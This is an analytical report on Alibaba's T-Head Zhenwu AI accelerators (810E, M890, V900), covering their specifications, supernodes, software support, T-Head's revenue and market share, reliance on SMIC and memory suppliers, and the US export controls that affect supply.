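The next chip was an open secret for years. Geopolitechs' *Zhenwu AI chip and Alibaba's three-pillar AI stack* recounts that Chinese engineers knew it as the PPU (parallel processing unit) and that details leaked out piecemeal, including one on the national evening news. *T-Head Unveils Specs of Its AI Chip* (Chen, 2026) reports that T-Head published the chip's specifications on 29 January 2026 under the name Zhenwu 810E. Alibaba had reportedly decided to support a separate listing one week earlier.

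Alibaba Cloud was already running clusters of 10,000 810E chips when the chip launched, TechNode (2026) reported. Mujtaba's *Alibaba Targets NVIDIA’s Hopper With Zhenwu M890 AI Chip* reproduces a T-Head roadmap that dates the 810E to the second quarter of 2024. Its successor, the M890, came out about two years later, in May 2026, although the public announcements were less than four months apart. T-Head now intends to upgrade the line every year, about as often as Nvidia does, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases new AI chip, stepping up hardware race* (2026).

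| Chip | Public release | Memory | Link bandwidth per chip | Number formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhenwu 810E | January 2026 | 96 GB | 700 GB/s | Not in the launch reports |
| Zhenwu M890 | May 2026 | 144 GB | 800 GB/s | FP32 to FP4 |
| Zhenwu V900 | Announced September 2026; sales planned for the first quarter of 2027 | 216 GB | 1,200 GB/s | FP32 to FP4 |

The V900's memory and link figures are Alibaba's own, published in Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy*. ChinaTechNews.com's *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China's most powerful AI chip* (2026) reports that they match a specification sheet on T-Head's website.

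The 810E and M890 both use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the accelerator to feed it data quickly. The 810E has HBM2e, and the M890 has the newer HBM3.

The number formats determine how many bits the chip uses for each number. FP32 uses 32 bits and FP4 uses only four, so an FP4 number can take 16 different values. That would normally be too coarse, but in newer formats such as MXFP4, a small block of numbers shares a scaling factor, which stretches or shrinks the values to suit the block. With fewer bits per number, a model takes up less memory and a chip can usually do the arithmetic faster. Using fewer bits also reduces accuracy somewhat, which matters more in training than in inference.

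### How many chips does a large model need?

A model with $N$ parameters, stored at $b$ bits each, takes up

$$M = \frac{N \times b}{8}$$

bytes, because a byte is eight bits. If each chip has memory $C$, the model needs at least $M/C$ chips, rounded up.

Take a model of 2 trillion parameters. At 8 bits each, the parameters fill 2,000 GB, counting a gigabyte as a billion bytes. Dividing by the V900's 216 GB gives 9.3, so the model needs at least ten chips. At 4 bits it fills 1,000 GB and needs at least five. The same model would need 14 M890s at 8 bits, or seven at 4 bits. (The shared scaling factors add about 3% to the memory at 8 bits and 6% at 4 bits in the standard versions of these formats, which does not change any of the V900 figures.)

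Real systems use many more chips than this minimum. An accelerator also has to store intermediate results for every token in every conversation it is handling, and this can take up a great deal of space when texts are long. AI agents have pushed the amount of text that a model can consider at once from 256,000 tokens to a million or more, according to a vice president of the chip designer Moore Threads whom 杨 (2026), in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*, interviewed. (Moore Threads sells AI chips, so it has an interest in large systems, but the arithmetic supports the point.)

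When a model is spread over several chips, the chips have to exchange results for every token. Many of the largest models make this harder because they use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token uses only a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts. This reduces the arithmetic, but the experts are spread over many chips, so the system has to keep sending tokens to whichever chips hold the right ones.

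The V900's direct links carry 1,200 gigabytes per second, twelve times as much as a port in Alibaba's newest data-center network, which carries 800 gigabits, or 100 gigabytes, per second. The real advantage may be closer to six times, because chip designers usually add up both directions of traffic and network companies usually count one. Even a sixfold advantage is large enough that engineers try to keep a model inside a group of directly linked chips.

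The best evidence that links between chips can matter more than arithmetic speed comes from tests of American chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis ran a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which links 72 accelerators, and on AMD's MI355X, which companies normally install in groups of eight. The two accelerators have similar arithmetic speed on paper, and AMD's has more memory. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 1.6T · GPU 对比* shows that when each user received 42 tokens a second, Nvidia's system produced 9,584 tokens a second per accelerator and AMD's produced 1,571. At 115 tokens a second per user, Nvidia's lead grew from about six times to 19 times. Better software probably explains some of the gap, but it would be hard to explain all of it without the links.

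### The M890 supernode

A supernode is a group of AI accelerators connected by very fast links so that they work almost as one machine. In the M890 generation, T-Head's ICN Switch 1.0 raised the number of chips in a supernode from 16 to 64. Alibaba Cloud began renting out these 64-chip supernodes on 12 August 2026, starting with its data center in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿里云上线灵骏真武M890超节点实例，可承载十万亿参数模型* (2026).

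Alibaba also sells a larger server, the Panjiu AL128, with 128 accelerator chips. Yicai's *Alibaba’s T-Head Launches AI Chip With Triple the Computing Performance* reports both this server and full-speed connections across 64 chips. The server most likely contains two groups of 64 with slower links between them, but Alibaba has not made this clear.

The 64 chips have a total of 9,216 GB of memory, and a message takes less than 150 nanoseconds to get from one chip to another, according to *阿里云灵骏真武 M890 超节点实例正式上线，64 卡可承载十万亿参数大模型* (钟, 2026). *阿里云：真武芯片超节点已成功适配Qwen3.8* (陈, 2026) reports that Qwen3.8, Alibaba's flagship model at the time, has 2.4 trillion parameters. At 8 bits each, these would take up about a quarter of the chips' memory.

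Alibaba also claims that one supernode can run a model of up to 10 trillion parameters. This is possible only if most of the model is stored at fewer than 8 bits per parameter. At 8 bits, the model would need 10,000 GB, which is more memory than the supernode has, but at 4 bits it would need about 5,000 GB and fit comfortably. The claim applies to inference, since training a model of that size takes several times more memory.

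Since August, Alibaba has used M890 supernodes to serve customers both Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI that also has more than 2 trillion parameters. This is the strongest evidence that the chips work, because customers would soon notice wrong answers or constant failures. Kimi K3 is the more informative case because T-Head's engineers could not design the chip and that model together, the way they can with Qwen.

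But Alibaba is an investor in Moonshot and runs Kimi K3 on its own cloud, so this evidence does not show that Moonshot chose T-Head's chips for its own service. Alibaba has also not disclosed how much of the traffic for either model goes to Zhenwu chips, or what each token costs to produce. TechRadar's *Rent a supernode by the hour* judged the supernode slower than Nvidia's NVL72 and said there was no public price for it and no information on its power use.

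T-Head plans to build supernodes of more than 1,000 V900 chips, according to the TechNode article *T-Head unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip* (Wu, 2026). The ordinary data-center network would connect many supernodes into a cluster of up to 500,000 chips. That number is a design limit, and nothing suggests that Alibaba is about to build a cluster of that size. By spring 2026, T-Head had shipped only about 560,000 Zhenwu chips of all generations.

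### How fast is the V900?

Alibaba's main claim is that the V900 delivers three times the performance of the M890. The comparison is between single chips, according to *平头哥发布新一代AI芯片真武V900，明春上市* (赵, 2026), so it does not depend on the larger supernodes. But Alibaba does not explain what T-Head measured. It could be theoretical arithmetic speed or the number of tokens a particular model produces. T-Head may also have run the V900 at 4 bits and the M890 at 8 bits, in which case the lower precision would account for much of the gain.

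The usual measure of arithmetic speed is FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second. A petaFLOPS is a million billion FLOPS. Downing (2026) pointed out in *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator* that T-Head did not give a FLOPS figure for the V900 at its launch.

T-Head also claimed a threefold performance gain for the M890 over the 810E. In August, Alibaba Cloud gave the same figure for training models used in areas such as automated driving and robotics. These models are generally much smaller than Qwen, so the gain may not apply to large language models.

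The M890 reaches 0.6 petaFLOPS at 16 bits, according to both Mujtaba and Peddie, in *Alibaba’s T-Head builds China’s Nvidia alternative*. Tripling that gives a rough estimate of 1.8 petaFLOPS for the V900. Nvidia's H200, which went on sale in 2024, reaches about 1.0 at the same precision, and its newer B200 about 2.25.

The M890's figure may be inflated. Chip companies often quote a speed that assumes the chip can skip half of the calculations because they involve zeros, but few models use this shortcut. Mujtaba calls the M890 comparable to Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, which reaches 0.6 petaFLOPS with the shortcut and 0.3 without it. If the M890's figure also assumes the shortcut, the V900 would reach about 0.9 petaFLOPS without it. So the V900 is probably between slightly slower than an H200 and almost twice as fast, assuming the threefold claim refers to this kind of speed.

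Comparisons with another Nvidia chip, the H20, are even less reliable. The H20 is a reduced version for the Chinese market, with only about 0.15 petaFLOPS at 16 bits but large and fast memory, which makes it much better at inference than at training. TechNode cited "industry insiders" who consider the 810E comparable to the H20, and TrendForce passed on a similar report, but neither described a test. Mujtaba writes that the M890 is three times as fast as an H20, which fits neither reading of the M890's 0.6 petaFLOPS, since the higher figure would make it four times as fast and the lower figure twice as fast. Someone may have assumed that the 810E equals an H20 and multiplied by three.

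Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called the V900 the most powerful AI chip in China. Its obvious rival is Huawei's Ascend 950DT, which offers 1 petaFLOPS at 8 bits and 2 at 4 bits, according to TechRadar's *Huawei Ascend 950 vs Nvidia H200 vs AMD MI300 Instinct*. Accelerators usually work about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so the estimate above would put the V900 at 1.8 to 3.6 petaFLOPS at 8 bits, which makes Wu's claim plausible on arithmetic speed. The V900 also has more memory than the 144 GB Huawei announced for the 950DT, but the 950DT has faster links, at 2,000 GB/s.

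Huawei is also further along with large systems. *From chips to systems* (Zhou and She, 2026) reported that Huawei exhibited a 1,024-chip supernode in Shanghai in July 2026, with a claimed 1,000 petaFLOPS at 8 bits. A V900 supernode of the same size could be faster, but customers cannot buy one yet.

### Will the V900 arrive on time?

Alibaba plans to begin mass production and sales of the V900 in the first quarter of 2027. In May, TrendForce reported that Alibaba had planned the chip for the third quarter of 2027.

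The new schedule looks tight. On 20 August Eddie Wu said that T-Head's "second-generation" chip should tape out (go to the foundry as a finished design) and enter production in the second half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Alibaba expects second-generation T-Head chip to tape out and enter production* (2026). Wu did not name the chip, but he described more computing power, faster links and the ability to train large models, which fits the V900. An advanced chip usually takes several months to come back from the foundry after tape-out, and engineers then have to test it. If they find a serious fault, they may have to change the design and wait again.

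Alibaba also announced the earlier date eleven days after T-Head applied to list, when it had good reason to present the chip favorably. EconoTimes' *Alibaba Plans Zhenwu V900 Chip Mass Production in First Quarter of 2027* (2026) repeated the date in late November but relied on the September announcement, so it adds no new evidence. If T-Head lists in spring 2027, investors should be able to see whether it has met the deadline.

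### Has anyone outside Alibaba tested the chips?

The V900 is not yet on sale, and no independent test of it is public. Companies can already rent the M890, but TechRadar described benchmarks comparing its supernode with the main alternatives as "scant at best".

Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller Chinese rival, has published more detailed comparisons than Alibaba, which has not named the rival chip or the type of work for the V900. On 28 October 2026, Iluvatar let journalists watch its Tiangai 300 accelerator run alongside an H200, using the language model GLM-5.3 as well as image and video generators. In July, 上海仪电, a state-owned technology group in Shanghai, had measured the Tiangai 300 at 1.05 times the H200's output per chip when serving a large model, according to 快科技's *国产GPU迈出一大步！天数智芯天垓300实测反超NVIDIA H200* (2026). Iluvatar organized the October event, and most of its other figures come from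 its own laboratory, so this evidence is much weaker than the SemiAnalysis tests.

If the V900 is at the bottom of the estimated range, a chip that already matches the H200 would be about as fast, and Eddie Wu's claim that the V900 is the most powerful chip in China would be in doubt.

### Can the chips run software written for Nvidia?

A fast accelerator is of little use to a company that would have to rewrite its programs for it. Most AI software was developed around Nvidia's chips and its programming platform, CUDA. Programmers use CUDA to write small routines, called kernels, that specify how the chip carries out an operation such as multiplying two tables of numbers.

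Most AI developers rarely write kernels themselves, because they work in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls the kernels for them. A rival chip designer can therefore supply its own kernels for the framework to call, and developers can keep their programs the same. T-Head does this with software called SAIL. According to 钟, PyTorch, vLLM, SGLang and Megatron-LM all run on SAIL without changes to customers' code. vLLM and SGLang serve finished models, and Megatron-LM is a training library that Nvidia developed.

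This should cover a large share of ordinary work, but it does not show that SAIL can run kernels a company has written directly in CUDA. Such kernels are most common at the companies that care most about speed, which are also likely to be the largest chip buyers. These companies may have to rewrite their kernels for Zhenwu or accept slower performance.

Software that runs on a chip may also need optimization to run well. After adapting Qwen3.8 to the M890 supernode in July, Alibaba Cloud reported that optimization had improved inference for AI agents by up to 1.5 times, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿里云灵骏真武M890超节点成功适配Qwen3.8，上线百炼提供推理服务* (2026). Alibaba has the engineers for this work and can consult the chip's designers directly. An outside customer running its own model would probably get lower performance from the same hardware, at least at first.

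*From Single Cards to Full Systems* (Chen, 2026) reports that T-Head took a step toward closing that gap on 18 July 2026, when it released SAIL as open-source software. Outside programmers can now inspect the code, fix faults and add kernels without waiting for T-Head. How many do so will depend partly on how many have access to Zhenwu chips. T-Head is only starting to build a community of programmers, while Nvidia has had almost twenty years to build one around CUDA.

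## Who uses the chips, and how large is the business?

Outside companies use more than half of the T-Head chips in Alibaba Cloud's data centers, but Alibaba almost certainly buys most of what T-Head sells. T-Head's revenue is probably around 10 billion yuan (about US$1.5 billion) a year. That figure comes from a single remark by Eddie Wu, because Alibaba's 2026 results don't list the unit's revenue or profit separately.

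### Chips shipped and customers served

On Alibaba's results call of 19 March 2026, Wu said that T-Head had shipped 470,000 AI chips by February, that more than 60% of its chips served external customers, and that over 400 companies used them. These figures come from Moomoo's machine-made transcript, *Alibaba Group Q3 FY2026 earnings conference call*, which gets T-Head's name wrong at one point, but National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth* gives the same figures.

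Total shipments of Zhenwu chips reached 560,000 by April, according to Yicai Global and *确认！阿里巴巴芯片公司平头哥已递交上市申请* (黄, 2026). In August, Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) reported more than 650 external customers in over 20 industries, but gave no new shipment total. 黄 was still citing the April figure on 10 November.

Cumulative shipments include chips that have failed or are in storage, and they don't show the price of the chips. A customer count gives a company that briefly tried one chip the same weight as a carmaker that rents thousands. If external customers were using 60% of the 470,000 chips, they had 282,000, or about 700 for each of the 400 companies. Few companies need 700 accelerators, so a small number of very large customers probably account for most of the use.

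It is also unclear whom Alibaba counts as an external user. Alibaba Cloud rents out accelerators, but it also sells access to models such as Qwen, and Wu said that T-Head's chips run these models too. A company that pays to use Qwen may not know whose chips it runs on. If Alibaba counts such companies, the 60% is a poor guide to how many customers chose a T-Head chip.

### T-Head's share of the Chinese market

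The research firm IDC estimated suppliers' shares of China's market for data-center AI accelerators in the first half of 2026. Reuters saw the report, and TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) relays the main figures.

| Supplier | Share of chips shipped | Chips shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 |
| T-Head | 7% | about 140,000 |
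| Cambricon | 5% | about 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin | 4% | about 80,000 |
| Hygon | 3% | about 60,000 |

The exact numbers for Nvidia and Huawei come from IDC. Both are consistent with a total market of slightly more than 2 million chips, and the other numbers in the table are IDC's percentages applied to that total. Because those percentages are rounded, T-Head's figure could be between 130,000 and 150,000 chips.

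The market shares are based on the number of chips shipped rather than revenue. Nvidia shipped about five times as many accelerators as T-Head. If its average price were three times as high, its revenue would be almost 15 times as large, but the actual ratio is unknown. According to 凤凰网科技's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it had counted, or whether they included the advanced B200 and B300.

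T-Head's third place casts doubt on the January claim by Caixin's source that T-Head shipped more AI chips in 2025 than any other Chinese GPU designer. Huawei shipped more than 300,000 in the first half of 2025 alone, over twice as many as T-Head shipped a year later. The claim is probably true only if "GPU designer" excludes Huawei, which does not call its accelerators GPUs.

IDC's estimate is also hard to reconcile with Alibaba's own totals. Alibaba's count rose from 470,000 chips in February to 560,000 in April, an increase of 90,000 in roughly two months. That leaves only about 50,000 of IDC's estimate for the other four months of the half-year. T-Head may deliver in large batches, shipments may have dipped as it moved from the 810E to the M890 in May, or IDC and Alibaba may count differently. If both sets of figures are right, T-Head had shipped at most about 610,000 Zhenwu chips by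 the end of June.

Market share usually measures how well a company competes for customers. For T-Head, it may mostly measure how many chips Alibaba ordered.

### One rented hour, from client to T-Head

None of the 650 external customers need ever have bought a chip. Suppose a company that develops self-driving cars rents one Zhenwu chip from Alibaba Cloud for an hour and pays 5 yuan. Alibaba Cloud bought that chip from T-Head some months earlier for 40,000 yuan, and T-Head had paid its foundry and other suppliers 25,000 yuan for it. Over its working life, the chip earns rent for 20,000 hours. (These are invented round numbers, and they leave out electricity, salaries and the rest of the server.)

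| Amounts in yuan | When T-Head delivers the chip | For each rented hour | Over the chip's life |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Head | 40,000 revenue, 15,000 profit | Nothing | 40,000 revenue, 15,000 profit |
| Alibaba Cloud | Nothing | 5 revenue, 3 profit | 100,000 revenue, 60,000 profit |
| Alibaba group | Nothing | 5 revenue, 3.75 profit | 100,000 revenue, 75,000 profit |

The 5 yuan the car company pays for an hour of use is revenue for Alibaba Cloud. T-Head records no revenue for that hour because it booked the whole sale when it delivered the chip. Alibaba Cloud spreads the 40,000 yuan it paid for the chip over 20,000 hours of use, so the chip costs it 2 yuan an hour, leaving a profit of 3 yuan.

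When Alibaba consolidates its accounts, it removes T-Head's sale to Alibaba Cloud, because a group cannot earn money by selling to itself. The group never reports T-Head's 40,000 yuan of revenue from the sale, but it does report the 15,000 yuan of profit gradually, as Alibaba Cloud rents out the chip. The group values the chip at the 25,000 yuan it paid to outsiders, so its chip cost is only 1.25 yuan per rented hour, and its hourly profit is 0.75 yuan higher than Alibaba Cloud's.

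In this example, only outside companies rent the chip, but T-Head gets no revenue from them. The 60% external-use figure therefore does not show how much T-Head sells to anyone but Alibaba.

T-Head's profit also depends heavily on the price it sets with Alibaba Cloud. At 50,000 yuan per chip, T-Head would earn 10,000 yuan more and Alibaba Cloud 10,000 less, while the group would still earn 75,000. Alibaba has not published the real terms, which may work differently. For example, T-Head could receive a share of the rent, and its revenue would then come in hour by hour.

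### How much does T-Head sell outside Alibaba?

Alibaba's accounts indirectly suggest that T-Head's outside sales were very small in 2025. In the June quarter of 2026, Alibaba combined T-Head with its cloud division in a new reporting segment, AI Cloud and Compute Services. Chip sales between the two should now cancel out within the segment, so they should not be part of the 18.3 billion yuan of sales between segments that Alibaba subtracted from its total that quarter.

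The new segment had revenue of 60.973 billion yuan in the September quarter of 2026, up 53% from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Alibaba Cloud Revenue Jumps 53% as Spending Deepens Cash Outflow* (2026). Its revenue a year earlier, with T-Head included, must therefore have been

$$\frac{60.973}{1.53} \approx 39.9 \text{ billion yuan}$$

Alibaba (2025) reported 39.8 billion yuan for the cloud division without T-Head. Allowing for rounding, T-Head added between zero and about 0.2 billion yuan.

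This difference should include anything T-Head sold to buyers outside the segment in that quarter. Even if T-Head's total sales were then running at only half the yearly rate that Wu mentioned six months later, outside buyers would have accounted for less than a fifth of them. Alibaba may have moved other small businesses into or out of the segment at the same time, which would make the comparison less exact, but such moves are unlikely to have hidden a large outside business.

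Outside sales may have grown since. Wu said in March that customers use the chips through Alibaba's hybrid cloud as well as its public one. In a hybrid cloud, some of the equipment is on the customer's premises, and the customer may own it. Alibaba also has revenue from "compute equipment solutions", which are presumably complete systems that it sells outright. It separates this revenue from the recurring revenue of its cloud services.

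Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth* (2026) reports that the segment's revenue from external customers grew 64%, while the recurring part grew 67%. The remaining revenue, which includes equipment sales, must have grown less than 64%, so customers do not seem to be switching from renting to buying. Alibaba does not disclose how many of these systems contain T-Head chips or which of its companies sells them. If Alibaba Cloud sells them, T-Head's direct customer is again another part of Alibaba.

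### About 10 billion yuan a year

On the March call, Wu said T-Head's annual revenue had reached the level of 10 billion yuan, but he did not split it between Alibaba and other buyers. Most of it probably came from Alibaba, since sales to outside buyers were small in 2025.

An AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's *Alibaba Cloud Revenue Jumps 36% as AI Strategy Pays Off* (2026) calls the 10 billion yuan figure "annualized" revenue, which normally means Alibaba scaled up a recent month or quarter to a full year. For a fast-growing business, the result is higher than its revenue in any completed year, so T-Head's 2025 revenue may well have been less than 10 billion yuan.

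Wu's revenue figure of 10 billion yuan is believable. If T-Head ships 280,000 AI chips a year, twice IDC's estimate for the first half of 2026, that comes to about 36,000 yuan (a little over US$5,000) per chip. The true average is lower if the revenue also includes server processors and other products. Even if Wu's figure were several times too high, T-Head would easily meet the HK$500 million revenue requirement in one of the Hong Kong exchange's financial tests.

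Alibaba does not break out T-Head's profit. The combined segment that includes T-Head earned 5.6 billion yuan of adjusted EBITA in the June quarter (profit before interest, tax and amortization, with some other items left out). Wu talked about better profitability in March, but it is unclear from the transcript whether he meant T-Head or Alibaba's AI business as a whole.

Alibaba published its September-quarter results nine days after announcing the spin-off, but they do not show how large T-Head's business is. 程 (2026), in *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期*, reports T-Head's plans for the V900 but no revenue or profit for the unit. Alibaba did report 17.9 billion yuan of revenue from AI-related products. This is what customers pay for AI services, whichever company designed the chips behind them, so it does not measure T-Head's chip sales.

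Registered capital is also a poor guide to the size of T-Head's business. *Alibaba chip unit T-Head triples capital amid AI hardware bet* (Cao, 2026) reports that it was only 10 million yuan until early 2023. Even the 1 billion yuan it reached in June 2026 is small for a business with billions of yuan in yearly sales. Alibaba probably supplied much more through chip purchases, loans or payments that do not count as registered capital, but this cannot be confirmed from the company register.

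### Why Alibaba's orders matter so much

T-Head could grow several times over without new customers, because Alibaba clearly spends far more on computing than it pays T-Head. Alibaba's capital spending was 67.7 billion yuan in the June quarter of 2026. At the rate Wu gave in March, T-Head's revenue would be 2.5 billion yuan a quarter, less than 4% of that. The comparison is rough, since T-Head has probably grown since March and capital spending also covers buildings and ordinary servers.

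On the results call of 19 November, Wu said T-Head would probably supply the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips after 2027, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). Alibaba is already training its next Qwen model on T-Head's chips. It also plans to buy more chips for inference from other Chinese designers.

T-Head can sell chips to Alibaba's cloud business, which is an advantage over a rival such as Cambricon, which has no parent with a cloud business of that size. But T-Head's flagship chips will go first to Alibaba's own model development and a few close partners, so other buyers may have to wait. As long as chips are scarce, T-Head's dependence on Alibaba is more likely to increase than to fall.

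Wu also told investors that profit margins in Alibaba's cloud and AI businesses should improve significantly by 2028, as chips made in China replace those Alibaba used to buy from outside suppliers. T-Head's share of that gain will depend on how much Alibaba Cloud pays it for chips.

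## Who can make the chips, and how do export controls affect supply?

Alibaba could use several times as many chips as T-Head now supplies, but T-Head depends on other companies to make them, and US export controls leave it few to choose from. T-Head has not named the companies that manufacture and package its Zhenwu accelerators or supply memory for them. The manufacturer is most likely SMIC, a Shanghai foundry that has far more would-be customers for its advanced production lines than it can serve.

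### What T-Head has to buy

T-Head's engineers describe in code what a chip should do, and electronic design automation software turns that code into a layout and checks it for errors. Synopsys and Cadence, both American, dominate this market along with Siemens EDA, which is German-owned but does most of its work in the United States. T-Head has not disclosed whose software it uses. In May 2025 the US government told these suppliers to stop selling to China without a license, then dropped the requirement about five weeks later during trade talks. A narrower control on software for the newest type of transistor has been in place since 2022.

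T-Head also can't license every processor design. The Financial Times reported in December 2022 that Arm would not sell Alibaba its fastest server cores because Arm expected the US and British governments to refuse export licenses. This may be one reason T-Head is designing its own core for the Yitian 730.

The foundry is the hardest supplier to replace. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, reportedly made the Hanguang 800 and the Yitian 710. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that a Chinese company was manufacturing a new Alibaba AI chip, but did not name the company or the chip. According to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026), SMIC is China's only "7nm-class" foundry. (The term refers to a generation of manufacturing that TSMC introduced in 2018 and has since moved beyond, to 2nm.) If a Chinese company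 makes Zhenwu chips with a process of that class, it must be SMIC.

T-Head's roadmap dates the 810E to spring 2024, when a foreign foundry could perhaps still have made it. Some of the 560,000 Zhenwu chips T-Head had shipped by April 2026 may therefore have been made abroad. If so, the total overstates what T-Head's Chinese suppliers can produce.

SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). T-Head has disclosed which generation of memory its 810E and M890 chips use, but not who supplies it. Chinese companies stockpiled Samsung's HBM in 2024, before US controls took effect. They were buying HBM2e, the generation the 810E uses. The M890 uses the newer HBM3, which could come from a stockpile, a reseller or CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary working memory (DRAM).

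It is also unclear where T-Head will get memory for the V900. The three generations of chip have 96, 144 and 216 GB of memory, which would fit six stacks of 16, 24 and 36 GB respectively. A 36 GB stack normally contains 12 layers of 24 gigabits each. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that CXMT unveiled 24-gigabit memory chips in September 2026. Those chips are a type used in phones, and stacking is a separate skill, but CXMT can evidently make memory with the capacity each layer would need.

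A packaging company then mounts the accelerator and its memory side by side on a thin piece of silicon with very fine wiring. Several Chinese companies do this work, but T-Head has not said which one it uses.

### Large chips and scarce factory time

SMIC can't buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses to print its finest patterns. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. SMIC instead uses older machines and exposes the same layer of a chip several times. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of a defect.

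Defects do the most damage to large chips. In a simple model, the share of chips that work is

$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

where $A$ is the chip's area and $D$ is the average number of defects per unit of area. With 0.15 defects per square centimeter, 86% of phone processors measuring 1 square centimeter would work, but only 30% of accelerators measuring 8 square centimeters. (SMIC does not publish its defect rate, so 0.15 is an invented figure. Designers can also rescue some faulty accelerators by switching off the damaged parts.)

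SMIC's process is getting better. *SMIC narrows Intel's metal pitch gap* (Li and Yang, 2026) describes a teardown of Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max. SMIC made the phone's processor with a third-generation 7nm-class process, and some of its wires are closer together than those in a chip made with Intel's 18A process. The teardown is weak evidence that SMIC could make large accelerators this way at a reasonable cost, because wire spacing is only one measure of a process and a phone processor is smaller than an accelerator.

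In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) report that 15 Chinese chip companies are competing for SMIC's 7nm-class capacity, which they consider a more immediate limit than the companies' ability to design chips. One competitor is presumably Huawei, which ships about four times as many accelerators as T-Head and also needs phone processors. SMIC's results also point to strong demand. In the second quarter of 2026, it used 93.7% of its capacity, its revenue passed $3 billion for the first time, and its profit nearly tripled. It also told customers to expect higher prices, which it called "fairer pricing". These results cover the whole company, and most of SMIC's lines make simpler chips, so the results are only indirect evidence of demand for the advanced lines.

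### The US rules in force

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs most American export controls on technology. It also claims authority over many foreign products made with American technology or equipment. Every advanced foundry uses American equipment, so TSMC and Samsung need BIS's permission for some sales to Chinese customers.

| What the rule covers | Main dates | Threshold | What follows |
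|---|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators going to China | October 2022, revised October 2023 | Processing performance of 4,800 or more | License needed, normally refused |
| Exception for chips like Nvidia's H200 | 15 January 2026 | Performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | BIS decides case by case |
| Foundry work for Chinese designers | January 2025, tightened 19 November 2026 | 16/14nm process or finer; 30 billion transistors | Foundry must presume it is making a restricted AI chip |
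| High-bandwidth memory | December 2024 | More than 2 GB/s per square millimeter | License needed |
| Chipmaking tools | October 2022, widened December 2024 | Plants making logic chips at 16/14nm or finer, or advanced DRAM | License needed |

BIS calculates a chip's "total processing performance" (TPP) by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number:

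$$\text{TPP} = \text{speed} \times \text{bits}$$

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets the limit at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 and also covers some slower chips with high performance for their size. T-Head's M890 reaches 600 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, a TPP of 9,600. If that speed assumes the usual shortcut of skipping zeros, the TPP is 4,800, which is still enough for the control to apply. The V900's estimated speed gives it a TPP of roughly 14,400 to 28,800.

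In late 2024, researchers found a part made by TSMC in a Huawei accelerator. Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer, had reportedly ordered it. BIS responded with the separate foundry rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). As first written, the rule let a foundry overcome the presumption if BIS trusted the chip's designer, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirmed that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025), BIS also added 16 companies, including Sophgo, to its Entity List of companies that exporters need a license to supply.

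No competitive accelerator meets the limit of 30 billion transistors. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, has 54 billion. The limit is also a problem for T-Head's server processors, since the Yitian 710 has about 60 billion. T-Head's next Yitian chips, due in 2027, would probably need a US license if TSMC made them, even though they are not AI accelerators.

In November 2026, BIS further restricted how designers in countries subject to AI chip license requirements can get chips made, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). One purpose is to stop Chinese-owned companies from ordering chips through foreign subsidiaries.

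The memory control comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). A typical HBM3 stack carries 819 GB/s over roughly 120 square millimeters, or almost 7 GB/s per square millimeter, far above the limit. The control applies to Korean suppliers as well as Micron. Memory already mounted beside a processor, as in an H200, falls under the accelerator rules instead.

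Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) notes that the December 2024 rule also expanded the controls on chipmaking equipment. These controls may have the longest-lasting effect because they make it harder for SMIC and CXMT to build new production lines. Since January 2025, BIS has counted any memory chip with more than 3,000 vertical connections through its silicon as advanced DRAM, a definition that covers the layers of high-bandwidth memory.

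### Is Alibaba on a US blacklist?

The Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies on 8 June 2026. It said Alibaba is affiliated with China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and so contributes to the country's defense industry (Tang, 2026, *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD as aiding*). The list has 188 entries, including CXMT (Stan, 2026, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*).

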